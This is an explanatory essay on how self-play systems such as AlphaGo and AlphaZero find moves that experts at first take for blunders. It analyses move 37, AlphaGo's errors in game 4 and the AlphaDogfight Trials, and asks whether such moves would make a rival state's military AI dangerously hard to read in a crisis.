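# Unfamiliar strategies from self-play and the problem of reading an opposing AI's intent

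## Self-play and the argument that a rival's machine will be misread

In self-play, a computer system improves at a game by playing many games against copies or past versions of itself. The AI company DeepMind used this method to build AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory by placing stones on a grid. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. A later DeepMind system, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Such systems sometimes play strong moves that experts at first mistake for blunders. The most famous example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee.

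Because of these games, some writers on security worry that a rival's aircraft or ships may one day manoeuvre in ways nobody has seen before, using moves a machine found by practising against itself. The officials watching may not know whether they are seeing an attack, a fault or something harmless, and may choose the wrong response. How serious this danger is depends partly on how these systems find their moves.

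### How a system improves against itself

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, a program that reduces the search with two neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that training adjusts bit by bit. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, so the program can ignore most of them. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position, so the program doesn't have to follow every line to the end of the game.

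Tree search combines the two. Before each move, the program explores many sequences of moves and replies. At each step in a sequence, it picks the move with the highest value of Q plus a bonus, where Q is the average value of the positions that move has led to so far. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

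Because of the bonus, the search can still choose a move that the policy network rates as unlikely. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of one half and another a probability of one in 10,000, and the two are otherwise equal. The search will try the first move about 5,000 times before it tries the second. If that trial gives a good result, Q for the second move rises, and the search keeps returning to it however low P was.

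Self-play makes the networks good, and a toy game shows why. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The system starts with random preferences and looks only one move ahead. In the first round of games, it wins whenever it faces one or two counters, because it can find the winning move by looking one move ahead. A player facing three counters therefore always loses, and the value network learns from those games that three is a lost position. In the second round, a player with four or five counters can find the move that leaves three, and win. Six is then lost as well, since every move from six leaves four or five. Each further round extends the pattern by three counters. The system thus learns to leave a multiple of three without being told to and without ever seeing a person play.

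AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, ran this kind of loop on Go. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on the subject, gives the scale: 1,600 simulated lines of play for each move, 25,000 games in each round, and 4.9 million games in three days. As the games come in, the training procedure adjusts the network so as to shrink a single quantity, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write for AlphaZero as

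l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's forecast of it, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. The second term is smallest when p, the network's move probabilities, match π, the probabilities produced by the search. The third penalises extreme values in θ, the network's adjustable numbers. The network thus learns to pick immediately the moves that the search found by looking ahead, and a search using the improved network then finds even better moves. No term depends on whether a move looks sensible to a person.

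### Human games, or only the rules

Silver and colleagues first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server, until it could predict the expert's move 57 per cent of the time. They then trained a copy by having it play against its own past versions, and the copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. The original still worked better inside the tree search. The researchers presumed that this was because people consider a wider spread of promising moves, whereas self-play narrows the network to a single best one. So the P in AlphaGo's search was a human prior, the probability that a skilled human would choose the move. Self-play influenced the search through the value network, which learned from 30 million positions, each from a different self-played game. AlphaGo could therefore choose a move that it estimated hardly any human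 would play.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained without human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the first program, describes how it starts from completely random play and uses one network both to choose moves and to predict the winner. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program built on handcrafted rules, after four hours of training, and then played 100 games against it without a loss. Neither program models how people play, so anyone who wants to know how odd a move would look to a person has to estimate that separately, for instance from a collection of human games.

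Some of AlphaZero's chess was familiar. Silver and colleagues found that it had discovered all twelve of the openings most popular with human players by itself, and had played them often in training. Its sacrifices were stranger. DeepMind's later account, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes it giving up pieces early for gains that arrive only much later. The account also quotes the shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu on AlphaZero moving its king to the centre of the board, which contradicts shogi theory and seems to put the king in danger. Yet the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had time to analyse thousands of AlphaZero's games for a book, found in its play a "very human sense of consistent purpose".

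### Why a crisis manager has to read a rival

A crisis manager is an official or commander who must interpret a rival's acts and choose a response under time pressure. The Quincy Institute's manual *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, which draws on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants, defines a crisis by three perceptions: a threat to basic interests, pressure to respond quickly, and a higher risk of war or major damage to the nation. The manager has to show resolve without provoking the rival, and willingness to compromise without looking weak. Which matters more depends on what the rival wants. A show of force may stop a government that is probing for weakness but may push a frightened one into striking first.

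Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* recalls that President Kennedy's main problem in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was judging how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which he could not learn from any estimate of the number of missiles on the island.

People already misread each other in these situations without machines. In May 2024 China held large exercises around Taiwan shortly after the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te. According to RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, governments could plausibly take the exercises for political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. The Quincy Institute manual lists habits that recur on both the American and the Chinese side, including missing a signal, reading catastrophe into it, and finding meaning in a silence that comes only from slow decision-making.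 Anyone who argues that machines will make crises more dangerous therefore has to show that they would make this misreading worse.

### The argument in six premises

Its proponents make the argument in pieces. Put together, the pieces come to six premises:

1. Self-play yields manoeuvres outside human expectation.
2. An observer cannot tell these manoeuvres from faults.
3. The observer cannot reconstruct their purpose in the time available.
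4. The manoeuvres carry no message in a convention that both sides share.
5. Observers fill the gap by assuming hostility or malfunction, and act on the assumption.
6. No available measure repairs this.

The conclusion that a rival's machine will be a lasting source of dangerous misreading depends on all six premises. If analysts could work out the aim of a strange manoeuvre within an hour, it would hardly matter that the manoeuvre was strange or carried no message. If they could not, but officials usually wait when they fail to understand something, the manoeuvre would still be puzzling but much less dangerous. Assuming a malfunction does not guarantee a calm response either. Just Security cites research in which national security experts were less forgiving of a mistake by an AI-directed system than of a human mistake, partly because they wanted to punish the rival for handing a lethal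 decision to a machine.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, made an early version of the case with Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google's parent company, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In The Atlantic's *The Metamorphosis* (2019), they wrote that AlphaZero made moves which people found "counterintuitive, if not simply wrong". They argued that deterrence and arms control depend on some knowledge of what an adversary has and how it thinks, and that control becomes elusive if AI develops weapons and tactics through simulation and in secret. They left open whether fear of the unknown would make states readier to strike first. Much of the trouble in their essay comes from secrecy, since a state gains by hiding what its AI has devised. Secrecy was a problem long before AI produced strange strategies, because even an ordinary tactic can surprise an adversary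 if it has been kept secret.

Their 2021 book *The Age of AI* comes closer to the six premises. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, the three authors observe that traditional strategy assumes a human adversary whose conduct fits a recognisable framework, whereas an AI that flies an aircraft follows its own logic, which may be "inscrutable to an adversary and unsusceptible to traditional ...". The point about inscrutability matches the third premise almost word for word. The remark about signals and feints is close to the fourth, but it concerns what the machine can take in, while the premise concerns what the machine gives out.

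*AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) provides the best examples for the first premise. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a simulated dogfight contest in which an AI agent beat an experienced human pilot 15–0. The agent had taught itself to fire while the two aircraft flew at each other head-on, a shot that pilots are not allowed to take in training because of the risk of collision. The poker program Libratus made bets of up to twenty times the size of the pot. Scharre himself sees such behaviour mainly as an advantage for whichever military learns to use it, and he worries about whether commanders will trust their own machines. He also reports that these agents are brittle and can play badly after small changes to a game's rules. This bears on the second premise, because an observer who suspects a fault will sometimes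 be right.

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks, makes the boldest claim about understanding. Andrew Hill of the US Army War College and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, argue that the creativity of an AI's strategic judgement is "inversely proportional to its immediate comprehensibility to human commanders". They reason that people understand a plan through familiar rules and historical analogies, while a system that optimises only for performance need not follow either. They add that an explanation produced afterwards may be plausible but have little to do with the computation that produced the plan, and that nobody in a battle has time to check.

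Hill and Blair measure nothing, and the proportion is a figure of speech based on a few examples from games. They also write about commanders and their own side's AI, so applying the claim to a rival's machine goes beyond what they argued. An opponent trying to read that machine has no access to it, cannot question it, and can't use Hill and Blair's proposed remedy, which is to run several independent AIs on the same problem and see whether they agree. But the opponent needs to know less. A commander has to judge whether a plan will work before risking lives on it, while a crisis manager on the opposing side mostly needs to know whether an attack is coming. Hill and Blair's opening example is also about people who knew each other. In 1863 General Grant left his supply lines behind to take Vicksburg, and his subordinate, General Sherman, expected disaster. Sherman went along because he knew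 and trusted Grant, whereas an opponent has no such knowledge or trust to rely on.

### The case that people will still be reading people

*Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that has run war games on such questions, argues the opposing view that new technology changes the character of statecraft but not its nature. States will still combine diplomacy, economic pressure and threats of force, and human decisions will remain central to strategy and crisis management, with algorithms in support. On this view, an odd manoeuvre by a drone is only one piece of evidence. The crisis manager also has the rival government's statements, the state of its reserves and ports, and what its diplomats are saying in private, all of which come from people with familiar reasons for acting.

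There is reason to expect leaders to keep control of the decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that leaders dislike limiting their own options on escalation and that militaries want weapons they can control. The article deals chiefly with nuclear forces, where that motive is strongest, and a government might let a patrol drone act on its own long before it allowed a missile to do so. It also concedes that there is not yet enough evidence to decide between the optimistic and pessimistic arguments. History offers the sceptics some support. CNAS (2024), from Scharre's own think tank, judges that "truly inadvertent wars are rare" and that few conflicts began without policymakers' authorisation, although provocative incidents can escalate a crisis.

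Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, offers some support for each side of the argument in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will machines make strategy?*. He describes Lee Sedol, losing to AlphaGo, glancing in anguish at the man across the board, who was there only to place the machine's stones, so Lee had no mind opposite him to read. Payne also hopes that nobody seriously proposes to hand geopolitical decisions to machines. If nobody does, a crisis differs from Lee's match because the rival's leaders have chosen to send the machine out and can call it back.

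It is less certain that those people could explain it. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher warn that even a country that uses an AI weapon may not know exactly what the weapon will do in a given situation. A leader on the telephone could then truthfully deny any plan to attack and still be unable to explain what the aircraft had just done, and the official at the other end would have to decide how far to trust the denial.

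## Strong moves that looked like mistakes

In a board game, an unfamiliar strong move has a very low human prior, meaning a human player would be very unlikely to choose it, but it maintains or raises the player's chance of winning. A beginner's blunder may have an equally low human prior, but it lowers that chance.

Most good moves only maintain a player's estimated chance of winning, because the estimate already assumes that both sides will play well. If the estimate were perfect, the best move would leave it unchanged and every other move would lower it. If a program's estimate jumps after a strong move, the program had been underrating that player's position.

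### Move 37

By move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo, playing Black, had already puzzled the people watching. The Go software developer Anders Kierulf wrote that day in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016) that professionals would have extended along the bottom edge at move 13, but AlphaGo played at the top instead. Two turns later it made a small threatening move that players usually save for much later. The Shanghai news site Shine reported that one commentator had never seen a human play move 13, and that another thought AlphaGo's odd early moves were perhaps mistakes that left Lee slightly ahead.

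On move 36, Lee placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge to claim territory on that side. Michael Redmond, a top-rank professional commentating in English, thought the normal reply was a move lower down to support a group of black stones in the corner. AlphaGo instead played a shoulder hit, placing its stone on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's and on the side facing the centre.

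The opponent usually answers a shoulder hit by extending along the edge, which gives the opponent territory there and the attacker influence over the centre. A row of stones on the third line encloses two points of territory per stone, because two empty points lie between each stone and the edge. A row on the fourth line encloses three. Players were used to hitting a third-line stone from the fourth line, which concedes two points per stone. They were taught that hitting a fourth-line stone from the fifth line gave away too much, at three points per stone. The edges matter a great deal in Go because 192 of the board's 361 points lie within three lines of an edge.

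*Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between the second and third games, describes one viewer's reaction to seeing the move live. He thought it was a beginner's move that would let White secure the whole right side, and he reports that Redmond thought it was a transmission error. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *what was so great about move 37*, describing the same moment from the video, says Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else because it seemed so obviously wrong. Redmond then called it a very surprising move, and his co-commentator, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake.

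The 2017 documentary *AlphaGo* (transcript on Coconote) shows how other people reacted to the move. One commentator says on air that he doesn't know whether it is good or bad, and another is delighted to have seen something original. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then advised its team. His first reaction is, "Normally humans would never play this one because it's bad."

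Lee Sedol seems to have left the room before AlphaGo's move was played. Scharre repeats a popular story that the move stunned Lee so much that he got up and left, but in the film he has already gone out to smoke when Aja Huang, the DeepMind researcher who placed AlphaGo's stones, puts the stone on the board. The commentators then wait to see Lee's face when he comes back. The time he took to reply is better evidence of surprise. Fan says that a player normally spends a minute or two on such a reply and that Lee took more than twelve. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* puts it at over 15 of the 95 minutes Lee had left. The figures may differ because they are measured from different starting points, since Lee was away for part of the time.

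Lee answered on the upper side of AlphaGo's stone instead of taking the territory the blogger had expected him to take on the right. Each side added one more move nearby, and AlphaGo then turned to the opposite corner. Late in the game, Lee had to pull his boundary on the right back by two lines. In Kierulf's view, move 37 made sense of AlphaGo's early moves at the bottom, where AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory.

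### When opinion turned

Fan changed his mind first, after about ten seconds by his own account. In the film he says that the move made all the earlier black stones work together, like a network. Other professionals were slower. On the day of the game, in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a thread started by emeraldemon on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one member passed on a rumour that the Chinese champion Gu Li and others had laughed at a move which may have been this one. Someone replied that they might have to reconsider. Another member noted that the Japanese professional Takemiya had played even higher moves when building a large centre, and would probably have approved.

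By the end of the day, reactions to the game were admiring. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's running account of the match, quotes Redmond calling it "a beautiful, innovative game". According to Motherboard, Lee said at the press conference that he had never thought AlphaGo's moves unreasonable. That seems at odds with how long he took over move 38, though he may have meant that he found no error once he had thought each move through. He says in the film that he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that merely calculated probabilities, and that move 37 persuaded him it could be creative.

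This change of opinion is weak evidence that experts had worked out why the move was good. American Go E-Journal reported that Hassabis said AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. They praised the move after AlphaGo won. A commenter in the LessWrong thread describes the experts going from calling the move a slip of the hand, to "I don't understand", to "this is known to be bad", to grudging surprise. The commenter argues that viewers were watching people learn in real time and were learning little about Go.

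Fan also says that a player can sense fear or reluctance in a human opponent, but that he could sense nothing from AlphaGo. He began to doubt his own moves, first thinking one good, then wondering, then finding it terrible. Huang's face was no help either. A forum member who had spoken to professionals reported that Huang's manner could mislead, because he had put down a mediocre move with great excitement in the first game. This is hearsay, but it is a reminder that the people around a machine can give cues unrelated to how well it is doing.

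### What "one in ten thousand" means

After the game David Silver, who led the project, looked up the probability that AlphaGo's policy network had given move 37, which was one in 10,000. Google, DeepMind's parent company at the time, described this as the move's chance "of being played by a human", and Fan describes it the same way in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Retellings often garble the figure. It estimates how likely a human was to play the move, not how likely AlphaGo was to win, so it does not mean that the program was gambling.

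Even as an estimate of how likely a human was to play the move, the figure is rough. It describes a strong player on an internet server, not Lee Sedol in a world-famous match. Players also choose such moves so rarely that the network had few examples from which to learn whether the right figure was one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Almost all commentators agreed that no human would have chosen the move, but this supports little more than the figure's order of magnitude.

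People also play moves like this. Google gives the same figure, one in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which broke AlphaGo's position and led to his only win. A low estimated chance that a human would play a move therefore doesn't show that a machine chose it, or that it came from self-play training.

### What stronger programs say of the move

Experts can now check the move with KataGo, an open-source Go program that also learned by self-play and evaluates moves better than the commentators of 2016 could. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (December 2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

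KataGo's main developer wrote in the LessWrong thread that a recent version of the network gives move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent before any search, so a well-trained network finds it without looking ahead. He thinks the move was hard to judge because, although the possible continuations are fairly plain, a player has to feel whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later. But his account also makes the move look less important, because KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes over the next few turns, other moves were about equally good, and Lee's reply was fine.

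The flat estimate is weak evidence against the move, since a good move normally leaves it flat. The equally good alternatives are stronger evidence, and they make it hard to accept the claim by Hassabis (2026), in the anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond*, that the move was decisive. He says that the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. It may well have been useful by then, as many stones are, but to show that it decided the game he would have to show that AlphaGo would have done worse without it. KataGo's analysis suggests that it would not have.

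There were other explanations of the result that day. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk, whom Hassabis quotes in his 2016 account, blamed mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he had used up his two hours and had one minute for each move. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, but notes that AlphaGo's own estimate showed a steady lead in the last quarter. The blogger thinks the move hurt Lee because it was "a blow" to him, and compares him with Garry Kasparov, who by the blogger's calculation played about 200 rating points below his usual level against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Lee's long think over move 38 also used up time he later needed. On this account, the strangeness of the move hurt Lee separately from its strength, and a bad move could have hurt him as much if it had puzzled him for as long.

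So move 37 meets the definition. Its human prior was tiny, and as far as today's programs can tell it gave nothing away.

### How the search overcomes a low prior

AlphaGo's own network gave the move a probability of one in 10,000 and AlphaGo played it anyway. The search rule that made this possible, average value plus a bonus, looks like this in full:

score = Q + c · P · √T / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for an even game. P is the move's probability according to the policy network, and N is the number of times it has been tried so far. T is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and the constant c sets how much weight exploration gets.

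Suppose a position has only two serious candidates. Move A is natural, with P = 0.3, and every line through it comes out even, so its Q stays at 0. Move B has P = 0.0001, but it is better than it looks: whenever the search tries it, the result is 0.1, which amounts to a 55 per cent chance of winning. Before its first try, B's Q also counts as 0. With c = 1, the search goes like this:

| Lines searched so far (T) | Tries of A | Tries of B | Score of A | Score of B |
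|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0095 | 0.0032 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.005475 | 0.005477 |
| 3,001 | 3,000 | 1 | 0.0055 | 0.1027 |
| 6,001 | 3,000 | 3,001 | 0.0077 | 0.1000 |

For the first 3,000 lines the search tries only A. A's bonus shrinks with each try while B's slowly grows, and they cross when 1 + N for move A exceeds 0.3/0.0001, or 3,000. The search then tries B for the first time. B's Q jumps to 0.1, far above anything A's bonus can reach, and the search stays with B. After 6,001 lines B has more tries than A, so the program plays B.

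The search in this example could easily have missed B. If the program had time for only 2,000 lines, it would never try B. A move with a very low prior also needs a good result on its first try, and the prior does not affect that result. If B's first try had come out at −0.1 by bad luck, the search would not have returned to it until about four million lines.

*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post by a reader of the original AlphaGo paper, infers why AlphaGo rated the move highly. AlphaGo judged each position partly with its value network and partly by playing quickly to the end of the game with a simple network that imitated people. The imitating network was unlikely to have discovered the merit of a move people don't play, so the high rating must have come mainly from the value network, which had learned from self-play. The post concludes that the move was not inevitable,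 because training involves a lot of chance and another copy of AlphaGo might never have met positions of this kind and learned to value them.

KataGo's 25 per cent fits this account. Its network, like AlphaZero's, learned its move probabilities from the program's own searches, not from people. The program no longer needs a deep search to find the move, although the move is still as unfamiliar to people as before.

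Such moves also appear in self-play games. Commenting on a game AlphaGo played against itself, Fan assures readers in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that White's move 20 is not a misprint.

### Giving away points when ahead

AlphaGo also played moves that looked weak because it was trained to maximize its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. Go players try to win too, but they judge one another's moves by points, so giving up points for no visible reason looks like a blunder.

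Suppose a bold plan gives an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points, and a safe one gives a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half. If each plan loses by the same margin as it wins, the bold plan finishes 12 points ahead on average and the safe one about one and a half. Anyone who judges by points will prefer the bold plan, but AlphaGo takes the safe one. When several moves are almost equally sure to win, the size of the win doesn't affect its choice, and it will give up several points to remove a small risk that a spectator has not noticed.

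During the second game, a member of the AlphaGo team said on the live broadcast that when AlphaGo plays a slow-looking move, it probably estimates a good chance of winning. He agreed with the presenters that this was a small "tell", a poker term for a habit that reveals a player's hand. Later in the game, AlphaGo's move 167 looked to commentators like a blunder that gave Lee a chance. The professional player An Younggil suggested that people might do better to read such slack moves as declarations of victory.

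The same objective causes trouble when the program is behind. If every move leaves it with almost no chance of winning, the differences between moves become too small to guide it, and it may throw away points that a human would keep in case the opponent made a mistake. AlphaGo's strange moves after Lee's breakthrough in the fourth game are an example. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo deals with this by treating the score as a secondary aim, so it can find strong moves in handicap games, where it starts far behind and other programs trained like AlphaZero do badly.

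Two programs that learned by self-play may look different to an opponent because their designers chose slightly different objectives. Someone who knew only that a program had trained against itself could not tell whether a retreat came from weakness, a secure lead or a fault. To start to tell, an opponent would need to know what the program maximises and roughly how it rates its position. In the second game, the DeepMind team was there to explain what the program maximises.

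### A sacrifice that took fifty moves to pay

The delay between a move's immediate loss and its later benefit is easier to see in AlphaZero's chess games, because chess players give the pieces rough values. A pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. A sacrifice gives up material on this scale for an advantage the scale does not measure, such as open lines or a trapped enemy piece.

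In one of the games DeepMind published from the 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero, playing White, pushed its queen's pawn to d5 on move 6 and was a pawn down by Black's eighth move. In return, it got faster development and open lines for its rook and bishop. Human players already knew this gambit, so a human would not have been especially unlikely to play it.

The next stage was less familiar. On moves 21 and 22, AlphaZero brought a rook to d6 and then f6, deep among Black's pieces. It later pushed its edge pawn to h6, next to the black king. On move 44, Stockfish's queen took a second pawn, on e5. AlphaZero attacked the queen with a rook, and Stockfish moved it back to h8, the corner square beside its king, to guard against mate.

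On move 47, AlphaZero gave up a rook for a knight, leaving it with 21 points to Stockfish's 25 by the standard piece values. Two moves later it moved its remaining rook to f6, blocking the diagonal along which the black queen had retreated. The queen had no safe move because its own king and pawn blocked two directions and White's pawn covered the only empty square. The black king couldn't move either. Stockfish could still push pawns, but it ran out of useful pawn moves, and on move 56 it gave up its queen for the rook on f6. That put AlphaZero ahead by 16 points to 14, and it won four moves later.

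A strong player would have seen that Black was in trouble by about move 50, three moves after the rook was lost. Someone counting pieces would have thought AlphaZero was losing until move 56, about 50 moves after the first pawn was lost. Once the queen is shut in the corner, the purpose of the sacrifice is easy to explain even to a beginner. Move 37 is harder to explain because its benefit lay in a general feel for the position, which KataGo's developer doubts anyone can usefully put into words.

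### How strong the evidence from Stockfish is

A sacrifice only counts as strong if it works against a good opponent, so the match conditions matter. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of its 100 games against Stockfish in 2017, with one minute per move for each side. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that the fixed minute prevented Stockfish from spending extra time at critical moments, that its memory for storing positions was too small for the number of processors it was using, and that the version was a year old. Stockfish also played without its usual library of openings. AlphaZero ran on Google's specialised chips, which makes it difficult to compare the hardware fairly.

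DeepMind answered most of these complaints with a longer match, published in 2018. The programs played 1,000 games with three hours for each side and 15 extra seconds per move, and Stockfish had more memory than before. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. That is 57 per cent of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 50 on the Elo rating scale used in chess. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against one with a strong opening library, and from preset starting positions.

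The later result is sounder and more modest. AlphaZero's style, including its sacrifices, held up over a thousand games, but Stockfish, an older program built on human rules, drew more than four games in five and won six. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine. Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, and later versions are much stronger than the one AlphaZero beat.

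### From the board to the cockpit

The closest military parallel so far is the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfight contest that Scharre describes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held it in August 2020. Eight teams built programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters in close combat with guns only. Heron Systems, a small American company, won the tournament, and its agent then fought a human pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset. DARPA reported that the agent won all five fights, whereas Scharre gives the score as 15–0.

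Heron trained its agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward that follows. Versions of the agent fought one another in a league, a form of self-play in which each version had to cope with a range of opponents, not just its latest copy. The company cited four billion simulations and about 12 years of flying experience, which are consistent if a "simulation" means a single step of about a tenth of a second rather than a whole fight.

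The closing speed shows why pilots may not practise the agent's head-on shot in training. If each aircraft flies at 400 knots, they close at about 410 metres a second. A pilot who opens fire at 900 metres has a little over two seconds to aim, shoot and turn away before the aircraft meet. A fighter pilot quoted by Scharre called such shots "almost impossible" for humans. The simulated agent had no body to protect, reacted in a fraction of a second and received the other aircraft's exact position, which no pilot gets in a real fight.

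This is weaker support for the premise than it seems. Human pilots rarely took the shot in training because a rule forbade it and people can't perform it reliably. The rule itself shows that pilots understood the shot. Scharre distinguishes advantages that come from precision, such as this one, from unfamiliar strategic choices like AlphaGo's, which he expects soldiers to find harder to trust. An officer who saw a drone fly head-on at an aircraft and open fire would be startled but would easily recognize it as an attack. The AlphaDogfight Trials produced nothing like move 37, a quiet move whose purpose experts could not find. Both sides in a dogfight also know from the start that they are fighting, whereas the dangerous moment in a crisis may come before anyone has fired.

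In real flights, such agents then had to work within limits. From December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force flew AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board who could take over. In September 2023, the aircraft fought practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the two had passed nose to nose within 2,000 feet at a combined 1,200 miles an hour, and that the safety pilots had not needed to step in during the fights. DARPA did not say who won, but it reported that the agents had followed the training rules that protect human pilots and that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software over 21 test flights.

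The training rules became part of the agent's task. An aircraft that has to keep a safe distance from a human opponent can't use the head-on gun attack that worked so well for Heron's agent, even if it learned to do so in simulation. Those limits are for peacetime testing, and a government could relax them in war. They would still tend to hold during a crisis, when aircraft from two countries fly close to each other and neither government has ordered an attack.

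Later tests moved away from close combat. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter against opponents too far away to see. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft and told the safety pilot when to fire, and on the last flight it faced a real Gripen D. At that distance, the other side sees little more than a radar track showing turns, climbs and changes of speed. Intent is harder to read from such a track than from a head-on gun attack, because many different plans can begin with the same turn.

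## Telling an unfamiliar strong move from a real error

Three days after move 37, AlphaGo played another run of moves that baffled the commentators, and this time it lost. ZME Science (2016) reported that they saw several moves they would normally have called mistakes, but held back because AlphaGo had already won with very strange play. The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* describes them wondering whether the moves were errors or unusual strategies that would eventually work, and they turned out to be errors. The argument's second premise is that an observer cannot tell an unfamiliar strong move from an error, and here the same program had produced both within a week, in front of some of the best Go players in the world.

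### The fourth game

On 13 March 2016, Lee Sedol played White against AlphaGo. He took territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build up the centre, and invaded late. By move 77, most commentators thought he was losing. His move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two black ones near the middle of the board. AlphaGo took about a minute, as usual, and answered with a stone diagonally below Lee's.

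Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87". 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo* reports his later clarification that the mistake came at move 79. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was about 70 per cent at that point and did not collapse until around move 87. For roughly eight moves, an engineer watching only that estimate would have concluded that AlphaGo's reply to Lee's wedge was fine.

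AlphaGo's policy network rated the wedge as very unlikely, so the search had done little to prepare for it. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (Solomon, 2016), a discussion among Go players, one contributor noted that people usually spend extra time on an unexpected move to check what they have missed. Another looked at a chart of thinking times and found that AlphaGo spent no longer than usual on move 79, its reply to the wedge, but did slow down at move 87. A human player's long pause would have warned spectators of trouble straight away, but AlphaGo's came after the damage was done.

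From move 87 to move 101, AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves. Some of them wasted threats that a Go player saves for later fights. A program that maximises its chance of winning has no reason to limit the margin of a defeat, but that alone does not explain why it would make its position worse. The way tree search averages its results is probably part of the explanation.

Suppose a quiet move leaves the program with a 30 per cent chance of winning. A crude threat would raise the chance to 95 per cent if the opponent ignored it, but leaves only 28 per cent if the opponent answers. Any strong player will answer. The search, however, also tries some lines in which the opponent doesn't. If those make up one line in twenty, the threat's average value is

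0.05 × 95 + 0.95 × 28 ≈ 31 per cent

The threat scores higher than the quiet move, so the program plays it, the opponent answers, and the program's real chance of winning drops to 28 per cent. On the next turn, another crude threat may look best for the same reason. More searching shrinks the error because the search gradually concentrates on the opponent's best reply, but a minute may not be enough. A program that is ahead is less likely to choose such gambles because its quiet moves already score well.

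### Whether move 78 really worked

Michael Redmond called the wedge brilliant on the day, but he had changed his mind by the next morning. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that he had gone through the game carefully and was convinced that the move did not work. He had also reviewed it twice with senior members of the DeepMind team, who were still trying to understand what had happened to their program.

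The better reply seems to have been the point directly below Lee's stone, next to the one AlphaGo chose. Solomon argued for it at the time but added that the wedge was still Lee's best try in a bad position. The reply was hard to find, and An Younggil, a professional commenting on the game, said he had not seen it.

Results from later programs support Redmond's second opinion. The amateur experiment *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* used an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. From the position before the wedge, Leela Zero searched five million lines, and its search never included Lee's move. It then played Black after the wedge and chose the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83, when it picked a different point. Two copies of Leela Zero played out the game from there, and Black won without any collapse.

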